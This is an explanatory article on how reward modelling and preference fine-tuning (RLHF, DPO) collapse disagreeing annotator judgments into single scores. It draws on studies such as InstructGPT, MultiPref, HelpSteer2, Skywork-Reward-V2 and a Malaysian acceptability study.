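# How combining disagreeing human preferences goes wrong in reward modelling and preference-based fine-tuning

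## How disagreeing judgments become one reward score

In preference-based fine-tuning, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and adjusts a language model towards the kind of answer they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote by hand. The people who compare the answers, called annotators, often disagree. The standard method still produces a single score for each answer, so some step between the judgments and the finished model has to settle the disagreement, though developers do not always choose that step deliberately.

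A well-documented early example is InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They then split each ranking into preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred answer. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. They used data from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.

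### From labels to a score

In an invented example, a user pastes in a friend's weak business plan and asks for an opinion to pass on. Answer A lists the plan's faults, while answer B praises the idea and hints at one problem. Ten annotators compare the two and seven prefer A, so the win probability of A over B (the share of annotators who prefer A) is 0.7.

To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A, it reads:

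P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% win probability, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding five to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most likely. Each preference pair contributes a loss of

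−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and the training procedure lowers the average loss over the dataset. For the business plan, call the score gap d. Seven labels contribute −log σ(d) each and three contribute −log σ(−d). The total is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = log(7/3), or about 0.85.

The gap records how the annotators split, at least for one pair with all its labels intact, but not why. The three dissenters may have skimmed the plan, or they may know the sort of friend who would take answer A badly. Bradley–Terry gives the same gap in both cases, and its usual interpretation favours the first explanation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on this problem, describes the assumption behind that interpretation, which is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy readings of one shared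 truth.

The formula also links separate comparisons. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to a third answer C, the two score gaps add up, and the model must predict that 84% prefer A to C. Real annotators' preferences need not match that prediction. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say the formula assumes that preferences depend only on score differences and that they are transitive (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), and that people violate both assumptions in practice.

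### From a score to a fine-tuned model

A reward model only grades answers. The developer still has to change the language model that writes them, which the technical literature calls the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting model. Training maximises

average of r(y) over answers y drawn from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

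The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and because the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers without the penalty.

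This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and never anything else. At β = 1, the gap of 0.85 produces a policy that gives A 70% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. Below 1, the policy gives A more often than annotators chose it.

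Since 2023 developers have had a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution and ran it backwards. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the loss leaves an expression with no reward model in it:

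−log σ( β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) )

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model, serve as the scores. DPO still aggregates the labels. Given all ten labels on the business plan, its target is the same gap of 0.85 and the same policy as in the two-stage route, because both methods rest on the same assumption about how people choose.

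### Where the split gets settled

Comparisons rarely get ten labels, as the one in the example did. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by just one contractor to save money, and a single label can't show disagreement. With one label, the business plan comparison would have been recorded as a win for A seven times in ten and a win for B the other three. The reward model can recover that split only if it treats many similar pairs as alike and averages over them.

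Data cleaning removes more of the disagreement. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") came from an interface in which crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped every comparison at the weakest setting, then gave the rest equal weight as wins and losses, with no ties. When a pair has several labels, developers often apply label majority voting, which replaces them with the most common one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this deliberately to remove noise. If seven people choose A and three choose B, majority voting leaves a single label for A. The loss becomes −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the reward gap d grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The gap is limited only by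 the network's capacity, its other training examples or the end of the training run, none of which depends on the three votes for B.

The loss also resolves disagreement, even when the labels are clean and complete. One score per answer cannot represent two camps with opposite orderings. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the two answers get equal scores, as they would if every annotator were indifferent. With more than two answers, fitting the scores amounts to using a voting rule close to the Borda count.

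All of this assumes that each answer can receive whatever score fits it best, but a real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters. Raising the score of a blunt answer about a business plan may also raise the scores of blunt answers about a medical diagnosis, where annotators voted differently. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise between prompts as well as between people. Halpern and colleagues treat the failures this restriction causes separately from those caused by the voting rule.

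Policy optimisation is the last step where disagreement can be lost. Even if the reward model accurately records a narrow preference, the policy can act as if it were a wide one, because the KL penalty coefficient β, not the annotators, determines how much a given reward gap shifts the policy's probabilities.

### How often early annotators agreed

In the InstructGPT project, annotators who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high; random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. The second group had not taken the screening test that the first had passed, so its higher agreement rate is some evidence against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from careless hiring.

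Bai and colleagues report a lower figure for HH-RLHF, 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. It is often misread as agreement among the crowdworkers. The figure comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were an unlucky sample. They chose to look at the quality of workers' writing instead of filtering workers by agreement.

The same average agreement rate can come from very different patterns of disagreement. Annotators would agree 73% of the time if every pair split them roughly 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. A majority label is nearly always a fair summary in the first case, but in the second, chance decides the label on more than half the pairs. Telling the two cases apart takes several labels per pair, which later datasets have and these mostly lacked.

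Pooled human preferences are one of several sources of reward, and it is uncertain how far these pipelines still describe training in 2026. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique, but it cites a newsletter post from 2024, which is weak evidence about the current generation of models. The same article describes feedback from AI systems as a major new trend. With this method, a language model compares the answers instead of a person, at much lower cost. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judging model applies a list of written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked by comparing a result with the known solution or running the code against tests, so the reward doesn't depend on an annotator's taste.

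The alternatives use fewer human votes but mostly leave the problem of combining disagreeing judgments in place. As Halpern and colleagues point out, writing a constitution also requires aggregation, since people disagree about principles too, and somebody has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. A checked reward avoids this problem only where a correct answer exists, so a test suite can't determine how blunt to be about a friend's business plan.

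### What the annotators are there to do

A good pipeline does not preserve every disagreement, because some come from annotators' mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If seven annotators prefer such an answer without checking the link, and three click on it and choose the other answer, the split is not evidence that they hold different values, and the label should be corrected.

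Whether a minority of three in ten deserves any protection depends on why the developer asked ten people. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of answers themselves. For example, they might judge whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral. Disagreement here means that someone guessed the designers' wishes wrongly, so averaging the judgments or taking the majority does no harm.

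In the second role, annotators supply evidence, and whether to use a majority label depends on the question. There is a decent case for majority labels on matters of fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine. If nine annotators are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and adding annotators raises that figure. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since people who share a misconception err together. If the question is whether a joke offends people, a 60–40 split is itself what the developer wanted to measure. Coyne recommends keeping the proportion because rounding it up to "not offensive" discards that information.

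In the third role, authority, annotators act as a kind of small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are and whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should take a position on a politically contested question. The choice of aggregation rule can't be settled by statistics here. Majority rule is the usual starting point in a democracy, partly because people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but this justification is weaker for a group that always loses. Authority also depends on a representative pool of annotators, which early projects did not have. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. At Anthropic, about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the data when the company first vetted them.

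Coyne assigns InstructGPT to extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and HH-RLHF to evidence because Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of crowds. This simplifies the sources slightly, since the InstructGPT passage Coyne quotes names the contractors' preferences first, then the researchers', then those of the customers who wrote the prompts. Coyne acknowledges that real pipelines mix roles and argues that this is where they go wrong, because an annotator told only to judge whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, personal conviction or local custom. Some of the disagreement in the data may therefore come from people answering different questions. Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with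 its own pool and its own rule, but concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

### Voting theory, and where the comparison strains

If annotators are treated as something like voters, social choice theory becomes relevant. It is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and it compares voting rules by the conditions they satisfy. Different reasonable rules can pick different winners from identical ballots. Under Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the field's most famous result, no rule for three or more options can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. Stated informally, the group must prefer A to B if everyone does, its ordering of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two and not on where they place a third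 option, and no single voter may dictate the result. Rules in actual use therefore cannot meet all these requirements. The Borda count, for example, relaxes the condition about third options, as Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains.

Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that which of the conditions in Arrow's theorem are worth having depends on the decision at hand. They therefore call it naive to conclude, as people sometimes do, that the theorem makes building AI systems on public input hopeless. They also explain why results about elections do not transfer directly to reward modelling. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks all of them. A reward model faces an unlimited supply of possible answers. Each annotator sees a tiny fraction of them, each answer reaches only a few annotators,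 and nothing guarantees that the same people judge competing answers. An election only has to produce a winner, whereas reward learning has to produce a scoring function that also works on prompts and answers nobody has judged.

Dai and Fleisig separate the problem of combining people's opinions on the answers they saw from the problem of generalising to answers they didn't see. They think research on RLHF has worked almost entirely on the second, which is reasonable only if annotators do not meaningfully disagree. They would supplement the classical conditions with other measures, such as how much welfare is lost because a rule takes into account only which answer people chose and not how much they cared. They contrast this with the 2024 paper *Social choice should guide AI alignment in dealing with diverse human feedback*, by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, which puts more weight on formal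 conditions, especially those about how voters behave.

Halpern and colleagues note that voters live with the candidate who wins, but users of a language model interact with the policy optimised against the reward model, not with the reward model itself. This difference matters for judging any repair, because a reward model can satisfy a desirable voting condition while the policy trained on it does not.

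## Confident scores for divided opinions in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Two newer datasets have several labels for each pair, which InstructGPT and HH-RLHF mostly lacked. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Their creators at first published only merged labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels with the creators' help, studied why annotators disagreed, and tested how reward models score the disputed pairs. They found that a reward model often scores two answers about as far apart when annotators are divided as when they agree.

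### How often annotators preferred opposite answers

MultiPref's annotators compared two answers directly and called them tied or said one was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between two answers' scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

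They call a pair diverging when annotators prefer opposite answers and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, or about 31% of the two datasets together. They also measured agreement with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. On this scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scored 0.268 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.389.

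These frequencies depend partly on how many people judged each pair. Suppose 80% of the public strongly prefers answer A and the rest strongly prefer B. Four randomly chosen annotators will include someone on each side 59% of the time, but three annotators will do so only 48% of the time. If the public is evenly split, four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight. The diverging group therefore includes pairs on which opinion is lopsided as well as pairs on which it is evenly divided. The gap between 39% and 24% is also weak evidence of which project had the more careful annotators.

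A few prolific workers are unlikely to explain the disagreement. MultiPref used 189 people, who judged about 225 examples each, and HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000, who judged an average of 75 each. By contrast, Anthropic's early data came mostly from about 20 people.

### What they disagreed about

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset using these categories. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

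| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

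In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The coders categorized this pair under length. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user writes only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The request is unclear, and the two answers reflect different but reasonable readings of it. One describes its own robustness in character. The other agrees to play along, prints a database command prompt and asks what comes next.

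The large difference in refusals probably arises because MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In both datasets, length is the most common cause of disagreement, and errors account for a minority. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more than 75% of disagreements involve things like complexity, length or the interpretation of the request, and conclude that it is wrong to treat dissent as noise in reward modelling.

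The coding doesn't quite support that conclusion. The coders could see how two answers differed, but not why an annotator chose one. Someone who clicked at random on the necklace pair could have produced the same label as someone who hates long answers, and the coders would have attributed both choices to length. Showing the same annotators the same pairs a few weeks later would help separate stable tastes from carelessness.

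The coders also disagreed with one another on some pairs. Their κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. Krippendorff's α, a related measure that here gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. The individual percentages are rough because at most 150 pairs were read per dataset, but the broader finding that plain factual error explains only a minority of the disputes seems more reliable.

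### Score gaps on agreed, tied and diverging pairs

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained separate Bradley–Terry reward models for each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained one version on labels merged by majority vote and another on every annotator's label, with each label as its own training example. They describe the test sets as 500 held-out pairs per dataset, though their HelpSteer2 results cover 576.

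They measured the win probability each model predicted for whichever answer it scored higher. The lowest possible value is 0.5, for equal scores, and 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. The value measures decisiveness, so it can be high even when the model favours the wrong answer.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
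|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

A pair counts as an agreed preference if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and as an agreed tie if most annotators called it a tie. The last row is a subset of the diverging pairs.

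The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on pairs where annotators diverged than on pairs where they agreed. When four annotators diverge, the largest possible majority is three to one, or 0.75. The model's average score on those pairs was 0.798, which is more confident than even that majority would justify.

HelpSteer2 gives weaker support. Models trained on it were slightly less decisive on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a regression model on HelpSteer2 to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness score directly. With merged labels, the average score gap was 0.811 points on agreed pairs, 0.412 on ties and 0.706 on diverging pairs, so the model's scores partly reflected the division. But on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the gap rose to 0.834, the largest of the four.

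That last group has only 74 pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2, so small differences between rows are unreliable. The groups also differ in how strongly people felt. Every pair in the last group has answers different enough for people on both sides to feel strongly, while the agreed group can include pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference. A reward model that responds to conspicuous differences between answers will give the strongly disputed pairs larger score gaps, which may explain the pattern. The large gaps are still a problem, because a large gap is supposed to mean that one answer is better, and here it may mean only that the answers are very different.

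### Why keeping every label was not enough

In the business plan example, keeping all ten labels instead of taking a majority vote gave a score gap that matched the 7–3 split. In the MultiPref experiment, keeping every label removed much of the overconfidence, and the average on diverging pairs fell from 0.798 to 0.663. But the average on agreed pairs fell almost as far, to 0.669, because the model had become more cautious about everything and was no better at telling contested pairs from settled ones.

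The two cases differ in that the business plan pair had its own score gap to fit. On a held-out pair, the reward model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. Because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, it may learn to reward length on a question about tax rules, where nearly everyone wants the detail, and then also reward it on the necklace question, where many people don't. It could in principle learn when people disagree about length, but a few labels per pair provide little evidence for that, and the individual labels aren't marked as coming from a disputed pair.

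Even a perfectly fitted model would score an evenly divided pair the same as one on which everyone is indifferent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps could still indicate significant disagreement. They measured this by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen non-diverging one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Small gaps did slightly worse than guessing on both datasets. With majority labels and all labels respectively, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 and 0.438 on MultiPref, and 0.482 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

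### Giving each score a spread

To fix this, they propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. Their mean-variance reward model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and they model an annotator's opinion of the answer as a draw from a normal distribution with those values. The difference between the draws for answers A and B determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

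When A and B have equal average scores, a single-score model would treat every such pair identically, but the model described here makes different predictions depending on how much the difference between draws varies. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.3, the predicted share of annotators calling a tie is about 90%. If the standard deviation is 2, about 20% are predicted to call a tie, 23% to significantly prefer A, 23% to significantly prefer B, and the rest to lean slightly one way or the other.

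Training adjusts the averages and spreads to minimise the KL divergence between the predicted shares of each label and the annotators' actual shares. It also treats the two scores as more strongly correlated when more annotators called a tie, to account for people judging similar answers alike. To flag a disputed pair, the detector compares the distance between the averages with the spreads. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues built another version that predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and looks for answers likely to get both 1s and 5s.

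The mean-variance model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, where the version that predicts the five scores reached 0.648. The claimed gain of 0.16 over ordinary reward models compares the best result on each dataset with a standard model. Modelling the spread barely changed accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices on MultiPref (0.664, against 0.663 for the majority-label model), but the five-score version lost about two percentage points on HelpSteer2.

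The gain is smaller if the original detector is reversed, which improves any detector with an AUROC below 0.5. On MultiPref, treating *large* gaps as the warning sign would have given the all-labels model an AUROC of 0.56, and the repair adds about 0.05 to that. On HelpSteer2, the repair adds about 0.13 after the same adjustment. Even the best detector puts a diverging pair and a comparison pair in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

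A detector also doesn't settle what to do with the pairs it flags. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing them or handling them separately during fine-tuning, which would be cheaper than collecting several labels for every new pair. They did not fine-tune a policy this way, so their results don't show whether users would get better answers.

### AI judges have the same fault

Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't help much. Using a standard judging prompt from the Chatbot Arena project, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often an AI judge named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on which response was better, 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed, and 42.6% of pairs they agreed were tied. The pattern was again weaker on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

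The judges also tended to favour complying over refusing, and answering over asking for clarification. When annotators were divided over whether an assistant should comply with a MultiPref request from the harmlessness data, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, with ties making up the rest. On unclear requests from another dataset, it gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and answers asking for clarification 6.94. A developer may have good reasons to make an assistant ask first, but this kind of evaluation would mark the assistant down for doing so.

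Zhang and colleagues then used their detector on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, they found 21 disputes about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance in all of them. Six of the prompts had an answer that asked for clarification, and that answer lost in five cases. These are small numbers from prompts selected for being divisive, but they show how a judge's fixed preference can be mistaken for a measure of quality.

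### A check with 25 annotators per item

Four labels are a poor estimate of how a population would divide, so a dataset with many more is a useful test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per item on open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, for a total of 18,750 ratings of individual answers and 12,500 comparisons between answers. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs they split almost evenly across all the available options. All the judgments concern answers to just 50 prompts, which limits the dataset's breadth.

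Jiang and colleagues compared annotators' average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to an answer. For all three kinds of scorer, the correlation with human ratings was substantially lower on the answers annotators disagreed about most, and it was also lower among answers that people rated as similar in quality.

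This agrees with the earlier result and covers far more models, but some of the fall would happen with any scorer, because correlations shrink when the items are more alike. If a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human averages, the correlation drops to about 0.35 among answers whose averages vary half as much, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Selecting answers of similar quality narrows the range in this way. Selecting disputed answers may do so too, because an answer that gets both ones and fives tends to have a middling average.

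The measure of disagreement that Jiang and colleagues used for comparisons between answers also can't distinguish division from indifference, because it reaches its maximum of 0.5 both when annotators split evenly and when all 25 call the answers tied. Their ratings of single answers don't have this problem because they measured disagreement in those by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating. The study is good evidence that reward models track human opinion less well on contested answers, but weaker evidence that the models are overconfident about them.

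*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for that claim, partly because it lacks a human baseline. They examine three results, all about the similarity of model outputs rather than the ratings used here.

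### The case for cleaning conflict away

Reward model developers have often treated conflicting labels as a quality problem. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced it from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach at a much larger scale, using 40 million preference pairs from public sources. More than 99% of those pairs have prompts or answers written by language models.

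Fewer than 20 trained annotators first checked a small part of the data. They worked from guidelines that language models had written for each pair, used search engines and AI assistants to check facts, and discarded a pair if they couldn't decide. Language models then labelled more pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples from the human-checked set. To filter the remaining millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues trained a reference reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair when its original label agreed with this model and with either their best other reward model or the AI judges. They describe the filter as correcting or down-weighting labels that contradict the reference model, and in an experimental version they put discarded pairs back with the labels reversed.

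As evidence that this resolves conflicts, they measured how often different labelling methods matched the team's own labels. Language models guided by human examples matched them on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. People working without AI tools reached 81% and 76%, and unguided language models reached 75% and 63%. In a separate check of the automatic filter, agreement was 86% on the pairs it kept and 92% on those it reversed.

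On objective pairs, the rise from 81% to 93% probably reflects fewer mistakes, since someone can run the code or look up the fact. The subjective figures are harder to interpret because they measure agreement with one small team, and the best method had been given that team's verdicts on similar pairs. It would have scored well whether or not other people shared the team's tastes.

Liu and colleagues have better arguments than the agreement figures. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to their starting data barely improved scores on standard benchmarks, while adding cleaned data improved them steadily. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up superficial cues such as text format. They describe this observation as under-studied, but it is consistent with what one would expect from contradictory labels with no information about who gave them. A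 model that can't predict the labels from the substance of an answer may rely on whatever surface feature correlates with them.

The benchmark gains don't show that cleaning is harmless to people in the minority. Liu and colleagues note that the pairs in several benchmarks carry a strong preference signal, so a reward model could handle every divided question badly and still score well. They also concede that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

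Cleaning is justified when the dissenting annotator would withdraw the label on seeing the evidence, for example that a program fails its tests, a fact is invented, or a link is dead, like those that impressed Anthropic's crowdworkers. It is also defensible in what Coyne calls extension, where annotators stand in for the designers. A company may decide that its assistant should give short answers and correct every label that conflicts with that, as long as it doesn't then present the result as what people in general prefer.

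Neither reason applies if the annotators' job was to show what the public wants and they disagreed about how long an answer about necklaces should be. Reversing the minority's labels in that case adds false evidence. This mistake is hard to avoid entirely when pairs are sorted automatically into fact and taste. About three quarters of the pairs in the Skywork data are classed as objective, but language models assigned those categories, and human checkers agreed with them only 87% of the time in a sample of 500.

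Dropping the disputed pairs is milder than reversing them. Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping them from benchmarks scored by AI judges, arguing that a question without an agreed answer is a poor test of ability. Dropping them is less satisfactory for training, because the reward model will still have to score long and short answers to questions like the necklace one, and it will apply whatever preference for length it learned from pairs on which people agreed.

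## Ties and arbitrary tie-breaking in a Malaysian study

Some pairs of answers have no winner to learn from. One possible reason is that everyone is indifferent between the two. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give a likely example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine, and one answer asks what kind of running interests them while the other asks what kind of program they are looking for.

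The other possible reason is that annotators have strong but evenly split preferences. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job, and half the annotators want a direct recommendation while the other half want a list of things to consider. Either response would disappoint half of them.

If a declared tie counts as half a win for each answer, the win probability is one half whether people are indifferent or evenly divided. The two answers therefore get equal scores, and fine-tuning preserves the proportion in which the starting model produced them. This does no harm when people are indifferent, but when they are divided, the half that prefers the starting model's more common answer gets what it wants more often.

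The same ambiguity affects how researchers look for ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu treat a pair of answers as a likely tie when the average gap between their scores, across ten reward models, is near zero. In one of their examples, a user wants to buy a men's suit and doesn't know how to begin. One answer asks about price, and the other starts with sizes. Perhaps nobody cares which answer they get, but people could also disagree about which is the better start, and the average gap would look the same.

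### What developers do with ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that annotation guidelines typically forbid ties explicitly, although MultiPref's did not. Some developers discard near-ties after collecting them. Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference but trained only on the top two, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models avoided most close comparisons by having a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers.

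A developer who keeps ties can break each one with a coin flip or count it as half a win for each side. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the half-win rule as a common heuristic for ranking language models. Ties can also go to the first answer in the list. This sometimes happens by accident, because the usual programming functions for finding a maximum return the first of several equal values.

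Merging labels creates further ties even when no annotator is indifferent. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and four randomly chosen annotators each have to pick an answer. A wins the vote 47.5% of the time, B wins 17.9%, and the remaining 34.6% are 2–2 ties. The tie rule therefore decides about a third of such pairs. If the training data has many pairs like this one, the rule changes the score gap as follows:

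| Treatment of 2–2 votes | A's share of the labels | Learned score gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discard the pair | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| Flip a coin | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Count half a win each | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Choose the first listed, always A | 82.1% | 1.52 |
| Choose the first listed, always B | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| Skip the vote and keep all four labels | 60.0% | 0.41 |

Discarding ties exaggerates the majority because the remaining pairs are the ones where the sample happened to be lopsided. Breaking ties with a coin flip gives the same average result as counting half a win for each answer, but adds noise. Breaking them by list order can reverse the majority preference if the less popular answer always comes first. Shuffling the answers makes list order equivalent to a coin flip, but without shuffling, if a developer always lists the newer model's answers first, that model wins every tie.

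An odd number of annotators prevents ties between two answers, but three annotators would still pick A 64.8% of the time, the same rate as four annotators with ties settled by a coin flip. With three or more answers, an odd number of annotators can still produce ties, including those from majority cycles, which a later section covers.

### Three answers and three judges

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what choosing a single winner leaves out. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions about contentious local subjects, including religion, language and work. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts. For each prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote answer A, GPT-5-Nano answer B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview answer C.

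Three randomly assigned participants judged the answers to each prompt. They marked each answer acceptable or not, gave a brief reason, and could accept any number of answers. After removing incoherent prompts and those with missing ratings, the researchers had 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning at least two of the three judges accepted each one. In one, a user asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues call the second answer "hidden consensus" because it disappears if a developer keeps only the winner.

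They then chose the answer with the most acceptances on each prompt and counted the wins:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts won | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts with majority support | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

B had majority support on one more prompt than A, and C was close behind both. Judging by wins, though, A seems far more popular than B and four times as popular as C.

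Ties may explain much of this. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances. Chua and colleagues describe the tie-breaking rule only as "arbitrary or implementation-specific" and do not state which rule they used for the counts. Breaking ties in list order would produce this kind of pattern, since A would win every tie it was in, B would win only ties with C, and C would win none. This explanation is an inference, and A might also have won more prompts outright, for example by getting unanimous approval more often than B while being rejected more often elsewhere.

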